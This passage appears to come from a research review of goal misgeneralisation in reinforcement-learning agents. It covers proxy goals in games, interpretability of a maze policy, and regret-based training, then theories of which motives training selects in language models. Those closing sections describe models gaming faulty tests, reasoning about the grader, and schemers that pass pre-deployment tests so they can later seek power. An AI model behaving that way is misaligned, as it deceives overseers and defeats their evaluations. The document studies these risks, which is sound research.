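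Langosco and colleagues try to answer such objections with a calculation in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. The definition builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of explaining a system's movements. The system can be treated as a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, or as an *agent*, which chooses actions that serve some goal. The method calculates which kind of explanation makes the observed movements more probable, without looking inside the system.

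In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The possible devices choose each move from only two facts: what is in the square ahead, and which way the triangle last moved. The possible agents each head for one balloon by the shortest route but make mistakes at some rate. Averaging over all the devices gives a probability $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ for the path $\tau$, and averaging over all the goals and error rates gives $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

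$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau) + p_{\rm dev}(\tau)}$$

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, so this difference favours an agent by about 940 to 1. When the triangle followed the walls, the numbers were 45.55 for agents and 20.09 for devices. The rule "turn right when there is a wall ahead" explains this path more simply than the idea that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

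A path doesn't have to be efficient to count as an agent's. One path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the calculation still favoured an agent, because a device would be unlikely to get there at all. A system doesn't have to plan to count as an agent, either. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its reactions. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple.

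Langosco and colleagues applied the calculation to four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid.

| Path | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
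| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second path counts as goal misgeneralisation because it is clearly directed at a goal but earns little reward. The third doesn't, because it no longer shows skill either. However, the researchers scripted these paths to imitate kinds of failure. They didn't run the calculation on the trained coin, cheese and key agents, so none of those agents has been formally shown to meet the criterion.

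The test also puts the device explanation at a disadvantage, because its devices respond only to the kind of square in front of them, not to their position. A device with a list of moves for all 400 squares could walk to the old goal from anywhere. A preference for short explanations would still favour the goal, because such a list would be long, but the result depends on which devices the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

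The coin agent is probably similar to the thermostat, because "keep right and jump over obstacles" is about as simple as "get as far right as possible" and predicts much the same behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a graded measure, which may suit such cases better than a choice between two labels. It scores how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. The score reflects how unlikely it is that the system's success at that goal is accidental.

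### The corner and the cheese

Reflexes explain the maze agents less well. The route to the upper right corner often leads left or down, and an agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. To reach the corner in many mazes, the agent has to respond to the layout of the walls.

Agents also kept preferring the corner when going there during training wasn't enough to find the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents, placing the cheese at random within an upper-right region that was larger for each successive agent. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In the coin game, much less variation had been enough. The number of counterexamples an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and a figure such as 2% from one game doesn't apply to another.

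In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on location. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Going to yellow things and going to lines would have earned the same reward in training, so the result is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to go to lines. Brown and Young's agents usually preferred shape to colour, so neither preference is inherent to reinforcement learning.

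### Keys that no longer open anything

The keys game is the clearest case of an agent pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that looked for keys would find plenty of chests along the way. In the test, keys were plentiful, but the agent still detoured to collect them all before opening the last chest.

The detour is a mild mistake because training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so taking 50 extra steps to collect useless keys reduces the value of the remaining chest by only about 5%. The agent did much worse in other episodes. The game displays the keys that the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures while chests remained unopened. Harmless caution could explain collecting spare keys, but not chasing the pictures,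 because the agent missed rewards that were still available. This behaviour also suggests that the agent was responding to anything that looked like a key.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi suggested that the agent may instead aim to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. If so, it still values chests and has only learned the wrong order. The episodes in which it chased the display count somewhat against this but don't refute it, because an agent that never finishes collecting keys would never move on to the chests.

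Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this difficulty affects any attempt to identify a goal. If a mouse runs towards cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these can be divided further. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score for it shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

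More tests can at least narrow the possibilities. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design the tests, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to new environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents, according to the paper. The key agent also fails the optimality assumption, since spending an episode chasing pictures of keys isn't an optimal way to pursue any sensible goal.

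This affects predictions about other situations, but not the finding that the agent kept collecting keys when they no longer helped. If the agent only wants as many keys as possible, it should ignore a chest once there is an endless supply of keys. If it also wants the chests, it should open one whenever the supply runs out.

### Following a partner into penalties

Shah and colleagues' partner-following agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training, the expert bot it followed sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order after the expert had gone.

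A bot that always went to a wrong sphere replaced the expert for the whole test. Because the agent was skilled enough to follow the bot around obstacles, it scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Training never directly rewarded the agent for following its partner, but it did require the network to predict the partner's position, which may have made the agent pay unusual attention to the partner. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the failure emerged unintentionally from earlier research on how agents learn from one another. The earlier researchers suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent would learn when a partner is worth following.

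A reflex could explain this behavior too, since "stay close to the bot" is a short rule. However, the agent could also continue the correct route after the expert had left, so it had learned more than to stay close. It had not learned to stop following when it was penalized, which it never needed to do during training because the expert was always right.

### An agent that removes its own reward

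The tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues brought about the change in its situation by itself. It lives in a 10-by-10 world with up to ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops. New trees grow more slowly when fewer are left. With $n$ trees standing, the chance that one appears at each step is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right)$$

This gives a regrowth rate of 0.29 with nine trees, 0.17 with three, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. Regrowth declines gradually until the last tree is gone and then almost stops, so the rewards give little warning of this.

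Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that the trees grew back in time, so chopping faster always earned more reward. The rewards so far fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". To see which rule the agent was following, the researchers tested it with different numbers of trees and scored it from 0 (chopping like an agent that moves at random) to 1 (chopping as fast as possible). Just before the collapse, it was still clearly pursuing trees when only one to three were left. After the collapse and the long recovery, its score was near zero with six or fewer trees and rose sharply at seven. At that stage, the world usually had six to nine trees.

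The agent recovered only because a tree could still grow in a bare world. With 256 bare copies of the world running at once, a tree would appear in one of them about once every 3,900 steps. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and then had no experience from which to learn better. Further training can't correct a proxy if pursuing it has already removed the experience that would show the agent it was wrong.

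### Questions with no unknowns

Shah and colleagues tested the language model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems without training it further. Each prompt contained worked examples with two unknowns, followed by a new problem with zero to three unknowns. They wrote 100 prompts for each number of unknowns. When the new problem had one or three unknowns, Gopher generated the right number of questions before answering, so it wasn't just copying the two questions in the examples. When the problem had no unknowns, Gopher tended to generate a needless question first, although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

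After the user replied that 6 was 6, the model correctly answered that 6 + 2 was 8, so it could still do the arithmetic. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. "Goal" seems a strong word for this, because the model may only have been continuing the format of a conversation in which a question always came first. It still counts under their definition, which requires only that the behaviour fits the goal.

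### How much the designed examples can show

Most of these researchers were looking for the failure and arranged the training to produce it. In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked how much the set-ups had to be adjusted to produce the examples, and Rohin Shah replied that the partner-following case had needed no adjustment. For the game with apples and shields, the team knew which mechanism it wanted to show and had to adjust the set-up quite a bit to get clean results. Training on 100-step games, in which the monsters often ran out, was enough to fix the failure in that game. Agents trained this way behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

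Shah and colleagues accept that designed examples are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice, but the examples show that a correct reward isn't enough to prevent it.

Outside games, it can be unclear whether the reward was even correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Training on mostly innocent questions might have taught it to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who compared its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers directly. Shah and colleagues therefore list it only as a possible example.

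### Inside the maze network

Looking inside a network can provide evidence that its behaviour can't. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During this agent's training, the cheese appeared at random places within the upper right five-by-five squares, so going to the exact corner would often have earned no reward.

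They first tested the agent in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the path forked, one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In some of the rest it went towards the corner, and in others it ended up at neither.

A statistical model predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork made a difference even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that worked out how soon it could get the cheese would care only about steps, because it can't walk through walls. This agent seems instead to respond to how close the cheese looks.

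About halfway through the network, the agent represents the maze as 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the location of the cheese. To test what these channels did, they replaced their numbers with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by indicating where the cheese is, although the 11% shows that they also carry some other information.

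The researchers could also steer the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the upper right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

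In a second method, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the agent's tendency to take the branch towards the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. A similar edit for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but reversing that edit didn't make it less likely to. Applying the cheese and corner edits together produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

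These edits may change what the agent perceives without changing what it values. Subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and any agent that goes to cheese must somehow represent where the cheese is. The 11 channels are therefore good evidence that the network represents the location of a goal and uses that representation to guide its actions. They are weaker evidence that it represents cheese *as* a goal, and the experiments didn't test whether it chooses a route by comparing where different routes lead.

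Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. The results would also fit several habits, since a habit can depend on how close something looks. Either description fits better than a single goal of reaching the corner or the cheese. A test with only a few mazes could therefore be misleading, because the agent would usually seem to pursue the cheese when the cheese was near the fork, and would more often seem to pursue the corner when the cheese was far away.

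## Experiments on which proxy an agent comes to value

Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation show that an agent trained in one particular way learned a particular proxy. Brown and Young varied the training across 298 agents and looked for rules that predict, from an agent's training alone, what it will pursue in new situations.

### Twelve objects in small mazes

Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The basic version has one target. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached it. Targets come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring), making 12 in all. The maze changes every episode, but the target stays the same for a whole stage of training. An agent trained on a red cross could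 therefore learn to go to red things, to crosses, or only to things that are both, and it would earn the same reward in each case.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue objects at this stage because the network receives red and blue equivalently, through one colour channel each. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. The other 190 agents also encountered distractors during training, which were objects that gave no reward.

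For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on each pair for 100 maze episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

An agent that had only seen one object at a time could have behaved erratically when it met two. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. If an agent chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses, no set of scores would fit its choices. Excluding near ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore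 fairly consistent, which is evidence of persistent behaviour but not of a represented end.

### Salience, persistence and inhibition

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature and black the least. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape. The maze walls were also black, which probably made that colour a poor guide to the target.

A feature's influence also depended on the feature it was paired with. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Red was rewarded equally in both cases, but the diamond shape competed with it less than the cross shape did.

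Values from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Agents trained on more features also went for more of the test objects.

When one feature already had value, the agent learned to value new features less, much as in blocking. Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value red, but it valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The learning curves suggest that the agent sometimes had little reward left to gain by learning the new shape. Performance often dropped when the target changed and then quickly recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop at all, because the shared feature already led the agent to the new target.

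The order of training mattered when two targets shared a feature. The cross shape often gained much less value as part of the second target than as part of the first. When the targets had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

### Each stage as a projection

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten, the same as the number of colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change the ten.

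In the simplest version, every feature is equally salient, and an object's value $v$ is the sum of the values $w_i$ of its colour and its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Training raises this probability by gradient ascent, with a small bonus for randomness that keeps the values from growing without limit. Each of the target's two features then changes in proportion to

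$$\Big(1 - \frac{v}{T}\Big)\, p\,(1-p)$$

where $T$ is a target value set by the size of the bonus. Learning stops when $v = T$. By then, each of the two features has gained half of whatever was missing at the start of the stage:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{T - v_{\text{start}}}{2}$$

Geometrically, this is a *projection*. The combinations of feature values that give the target a total of $T$ form a flat surface. Training moves the agent's values to the nearest point on it, so they change no more than the new target requires.

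Suppose an agent starts with every value at 0, trains on a red cross and then trains on a red diamond.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross in total | Red diamond in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | $T/2$ | $T/2$ | 0 | $T$ | $T/2$ |
| After the red diamond | $3T/4$ | $T/2$ | $T/4$ | $5T/4$ | $T$ |

At the start of the second stage, red already gives the red diamond half of its target value. Red and the diamond shape share the remaining half, so each gains $T/4$. The cross shape keeps its $T/2$ because nothing in the second stage affects it. In a maze with both objects, the agent will favour the red cross, even though its latest training rewarded only the red diamond. The second stage made the red cross more attractive than before because it raised the value of red.

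Reversing the order of the targets swaps the values of cross and diamond. If the second target had been a blue diamond, all four features would have ended at $T/2$ in either order. This matches the finding that order matters little when targets share no features.

The full model adds a *salience matrix*, which describes how strongly each feature responds to training and how training on one feature affects the others. When values start at 0, the fitted matrix gives a cross 67% of a red cross's value but a diamond only 44% of a red diamond's. It also implies that training on diamonds raises the value of circles and training on crosses lowers the value of rings. With these saliences, the old target in the example ends at about $1.30T$ and the new one at $T$, so the conclusion doesn't depend on treating all features as equally salient.

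The model also predicts that adding a red cross to the second-stage mazes as a distractor would correct the agent. With equal salience and $T$ at its fitted value of 1.43, the agent would at first reach the cross in 58% of episodes, the diamond in 28% and neither in 14%. The first update would then change the values of diamond (the shape that distinguishes the new target), red (the shared colour) and cross (the old shape) in the proportions +0.72, +0.14 and −0.58.

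### Where the model fits less well

Brown and Young measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. In four tests, they compared the model with four variants and a baseline that gives every outcome an equal chance. The full model had the smallest error in every test. The table below covers three of the variants, the baseline and two of the tests. In one of these two tests, they used all the data for both fitting and evaluation. In the other, they fitted the model to one-stage agents and evaluated it on two-stage agents.

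| Version | Error on all the data | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Counts only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Counting only the last stage makes the predictions much worse, which is further evidence that early values persist. But ignoring the order of the stages barely changes them in the first test. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture the effect of order. The difference may be small partly because order matters mainly when two targets share exactly one feature, which was true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors. Order made more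 difference in the second test, where the model had to predict the effects of a kind of training it hadn't been fitted to.

Some of the remaining error comes from treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Even feature values fitted directly to each agent's choices would leave an error of 0.125. A sum couldn't describe an agent that had learned to value red crosses more than its separate values for red things and crosses would predict.

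Brown and Young trained each of the 298 agents only once, so chance may have influenced individual cases such as the red-diamond agent. The averages over many agents are more reliable. All the agents used the same type of small convolutional network, the same learning algorithm (PPO) and the same kind of maze, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other networks or games. Indeed, one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents preferred an object of the right colour to one of the right shape.

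### Starved gradients and easy features

Inhibition in these agents resembles an effect that *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) studies in networks that classify examples. A classifier usually learns most from the examples it gets wrong. With the standard loss for two classes, each example pushes the network's output toward the right answer with strength $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ measures how confidently the network already gives that answer. The strength is 0.5 when $m$ is 0 but only 0.007 when $m$ is 5. Once the network has learned one feature that makes it confident, the examples containing that feature push it very little, and it may never learn their other features.

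Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, strengthening the stronger of two features lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The setting has two classes, a network whose output is a linear function of its adjustable numbers, and two features whose learning is linked in a particular way. They argue, but haven't proved, that the same effect is a leading reason ordinary networks rely on superficial features.

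In one experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The images were coloured, and the colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network got 23.7% of the test images right. When it was trained with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming too confident, it got 68.4% right. The penalised network still learned the colour. When the researchers showed it colour without digits, it did as badly as the ordinary network, but it was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

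Colour was the better guide during training in that experiment, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong and shape could predict only 75% of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks choose an easier feature over a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the right answer, from *availability*, how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. In artificial data, they held the predictivity of one feature at 90% and made another feature less predictive but more available, for example by giving it a larger scale. If the second feature was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the more predictive one. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available feature. The same effect appeared in images, where a network relied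 more on the colour of a large circle than on the more predictive colour of a small square.

Hermann and colleagues also proved, using several approximations, that this bias is present in a simple two-layer network with a common nonlinear unit and absent in a linear one. Their proof assumes that examples vary little around the average of their class. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped that assumption and found that linear networks can be biased too, when a shortcut works for most of the training examples. Suppose the examples fall into groups whose averages lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. A group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data then influences the trained network's output by

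$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within the groups. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, a group with 95% of the data has an influence of 0.99 and a group with 5% has 0.83. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the figures are 0.49 and 0.05. In noisy data, the rare examples that contradict a shortcut therefore count for very little, even after training has finished. Lim and colleagues show that this imbalance can survive the penalty on large outputs, so overconfidence can't be its only cause.

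These results all concern classifiers. Brown and Young say the inhibition in their agents is consistent with gradient starvation, but they didn't measure whether the agents' gradients shrank in this way. They also mention *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because a new feature gained much less value when the two targets shared their other feature than when they shared nothing. A general loss of plasticity should affect both cases.

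*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides more direct evidence that availability matters in reinforcement learning. In one of its games, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which nearly always lies on a dish during training. The mouse's network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. The researchers gave the cheese one grid and varied the number of identical grids for the dish. With one dish grid, ordinary training usually produced mice that went for the cheese, even if the cheese and the dish were rarely apart during training. Adding more dish grids made training much more likely to produce mice that went for the dish. The extra grids added no information and left the rewards unchanged, so the difference must come from how easily the network could detect the dish.

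### When the proxy and the goal rarely disagree

In that game, the distinguishing levels are the training mazes where the cheese is away from the dish. If they make up 0.1% of training, a mouse that always goes to the dish loses at most 0.1% of a perfect average score, and ordinary training can stop with a shortfall that small.

Chance makes the problem worse when distinguishing levels are rare. The researchers trained on batches of 256 levels. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, 77% of batches contain none, so the mouse goes for long stretches without any experience that counts against going to the dish. If 10% of levels are distinguishing, an average batch contains about 26 of them.

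The researchers tested ordinary training in three games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The first was the game with the dish. In the second, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of the maze. The third was a version of keys and chests, in which ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, and distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. In the corner and keys games, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy, even though the researchers had given the dish six grids to make the failure easier to produce.

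Longer training helped a little. With the dish, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy after 200 million steps when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

The alternative methods look for levels on which the agent does much worse than it could. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is its shortfall from the best possible expected return:

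$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

A mouse that always goes to the dish has no regret when the cheese is on the dish, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. *Minimax-regret training* pairs the agent with an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, while the agent learns to reduce that regret. The adversary doesn't need a description of the proxy.

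The paper proves that this rules out the failure. An agent that played every level perfectly would have no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. An agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average in any new mixture of the same levels. The proof only holds if the agent can see everything relevant about the level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

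The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler method, training on the levels where the agent scores lowest, but the adversary mostly picked levels that nobody could solve. In the game with the corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of ordinary levels, but in most runs such levels made up around 80% of the adversary's choices. The agents learned little and did badly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has no regret, because the agent's score and the best possible score are both 0.

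The experiments used two existing approximations of minimax-regret training. *Prioritised level replay* samples levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains the agent on those. *ACCEL* also edits these levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, so the collection fills with variants of the most useful ones. In the main experiments, the edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

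Both methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than ordinary training did. With the corner, they prevented the failure when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. The most successful version, which combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, including one in 100,000. These methods took about twice as much computing time as ordinary training for the same number of training steps, because they also ran the agent on levels only to estimate its regret.

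### Where the search for regret failed

In small mazes, a program can calculate the best possible return exactly by finding the shortest route to the cheese or comparing every useful order of collecting keys and chests. In larger tasks, the best possible return is usually unknown, so the researchers also tested estimating it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return there by luck. Its poor performance therefore looked close to the best possible, and the adversary had no incentive to select those levels.

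The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. When these were extremely rare, most versions failed, and when there were none, the main versions had nothing to amplify. ACCEL succeeded even then if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers moved the cheese around a fixed maze, some agents trained with regret-based methods reached it in most positions but not all.

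If the reward on the rare levels favours the wrong behaviour, the adversary will choose levels where the agent falls short of that behaviour, and training on them will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

An adversary also cannot expose a preference that doesn't affect the agent's behavior in any of its levels. Brown and Young's two-stage agents could keep preferring the old target without incurring any regret, because the second-stage mazes in the basic training never contained that target.

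## Theories of which motives training selects in language models

Unlike a maze agent that sees only walls and cheese, a large language model can represent the process that scores it, because it was pretrained on text about test suites, reward models and human raters. During reinforcement learning, the model may therefore reason about the grader, and training can reinforce that reasoning like any other step. The model might thus learn to pursue reward itself.

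Suppose developers reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests. The model may come to care about the task, which is to write working code. It may care about something that accompanies the reward, such as a clean test report. Or it may care about the reward itself, and do whatever it believes will score well. While the tests are sound, all three motives produce the same code. If one test is wrong, a model that cares about working code will fail it, and models with the other two motives will find a way to pass. If the grader then stops using the tests, only the model that cares about reward will change its behavior.

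*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" mostly to mean high-level features inside a model, which sit between its input and the lower-level features that select its next words. The word "motive" here implies nothing about whether a model has feelings.

### Reward strengthens whatever came before it

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that *reward is not the optimisation target*. Many people had assumed that a capable agent trained on reward would want reward, and would eventually seize control of whatever delivers it. Turner objected that the policy-gradient rule uses reward only to set the size and direction of each update. If a robot earns reward for picking up litter, training strengthens a circuit that makes it reach for litter in the centre of its view, but doesn't add the thought that reaching will get it reward.

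In one of Turner's examples, a person watches a robot over a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the robot makes them smile. A common prediction is that the robot will become clever, kill the person and press the button forever. Another is that it will paralyse the person's face into a smile. Turner thought the first possible but improbable and the second highly speculative, since each assumes that training has made the agent care about one particular quantity. He instead expected the robot to learn a range of habits triggered by particular situations, such as telling a joke when a person is near.

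One reply is that training tends to find solutions that take few parameters to implement, and a general problem-solver with a short list of aims may need fewer than a separate habit for every situation. Turner answered that planning from scratch at every step wastes computation that stored habits would save, and that people, who are general reasoners, don't consult one simple objective in every situation. Even if training does favor compact solutions, the result need not be an agent that values reward, because other simple aims could match reward almost perfectly throughout training. The reply also depends on how varied the training is. A robot trained only on smiles gains little from general problem-solving, while one trained on thousands of different tasks might gain a lot.

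A more damaging reply for language models uses Turner's own premise. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, it will strengthen thoughts about the grader whenever those precede high scores. This has happened in training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, where reward-seeking reasoning emerged without anyone intending it. Turner's argument therefore shows that we can't infer that a model wants reward just because it was trained on reward, but it leaves open how often models will come to want it.

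### Goals that accompany reward everywhere

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo and colleagues, gives a partial answer by arguing that training should favour goals that consistently correlate with reward across many tasks. Reaching the end wall correlated with reward only in the coin game. A model trained on thousands of tasks would gain nothing from such a goal in most of them.

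Ngo and colleagues describe three ways an unintended goal could stay correlated with reward across tasks. Raters may make the same mistake on many tasks, such as rewarding answers that sound right, which would favour the goal of being convincing. The feedback mechanism accompanies reward on every task, which would favour the goal of getting a high recorded score. Many real tasks also require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them.

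Varied training should therefore remove many of the proxies found in games and leave the more general ones. The intended goal is also general, and a model that pursues it should do well wherever the reward is accurate. But that model loses reward each time the raters are wrong, while a model that pursues a high recorded score doesn't.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioural selection model* puts these arguments into a common form. It treats behaviour as produced jointly by many *cognitive patterns*, computations that affect an AI model's actions in certain contexts. A pattern has influence if removing it would change what the AI model does. It gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it, but its final influence also depends on how likely it was at the start.

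To use the model, one first draws a chain of causes. For example, a coding model's actions determine how many tests pass and how a reward model scores the answer, which add up to the reward. The reward determines which patterns will influence the deployed model, and that influence has further effects on the world. One then places a motive somewhere on the chain and asks whether pursuing it competently would lead training to strengthen it.

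Which motives training selects can depend on the model's abilities. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, it also earns real reward, and training reinforces the motive. If it can edit the log without changing the number that training uses, it can satisfy the motive without earning any reward, and in that case training doesn't reinforce the motive.

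Several different motives can earn the maximum reward in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups them into three families. A *fitness-seeker* wants to influence the deployed model, or wants something that directly leads to this influence, such as reward. A *schemer* wants something that such influence would make possible, perhaps a long-term goal that requires power, and earns reward as a means to that end. A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as "pass the tests" in coding and "please the reward model" in conversation, that together earn the maximum reward. All three can behave identically in training. After deployment, a schemer would probably seek power, while a kludge might just continue its training habits.

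The motive that developers intend usually earns less than the maximum reward. For example, a model that wants to follow instructions loses reward whenever breaking them would score better. The intended motive could still survive training, because developers stop long before behaviour is optimal. A few narrow bad habits could also make up the missing reward while the intended motive controls the rest of the model's behaviour.

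Developers also select models after training by testing them and deciding which to release. A model that openly pursues reward at its users' expense may do well in training and then fail these tests. A schemer has a reason to pass them because it needs to be deployed.

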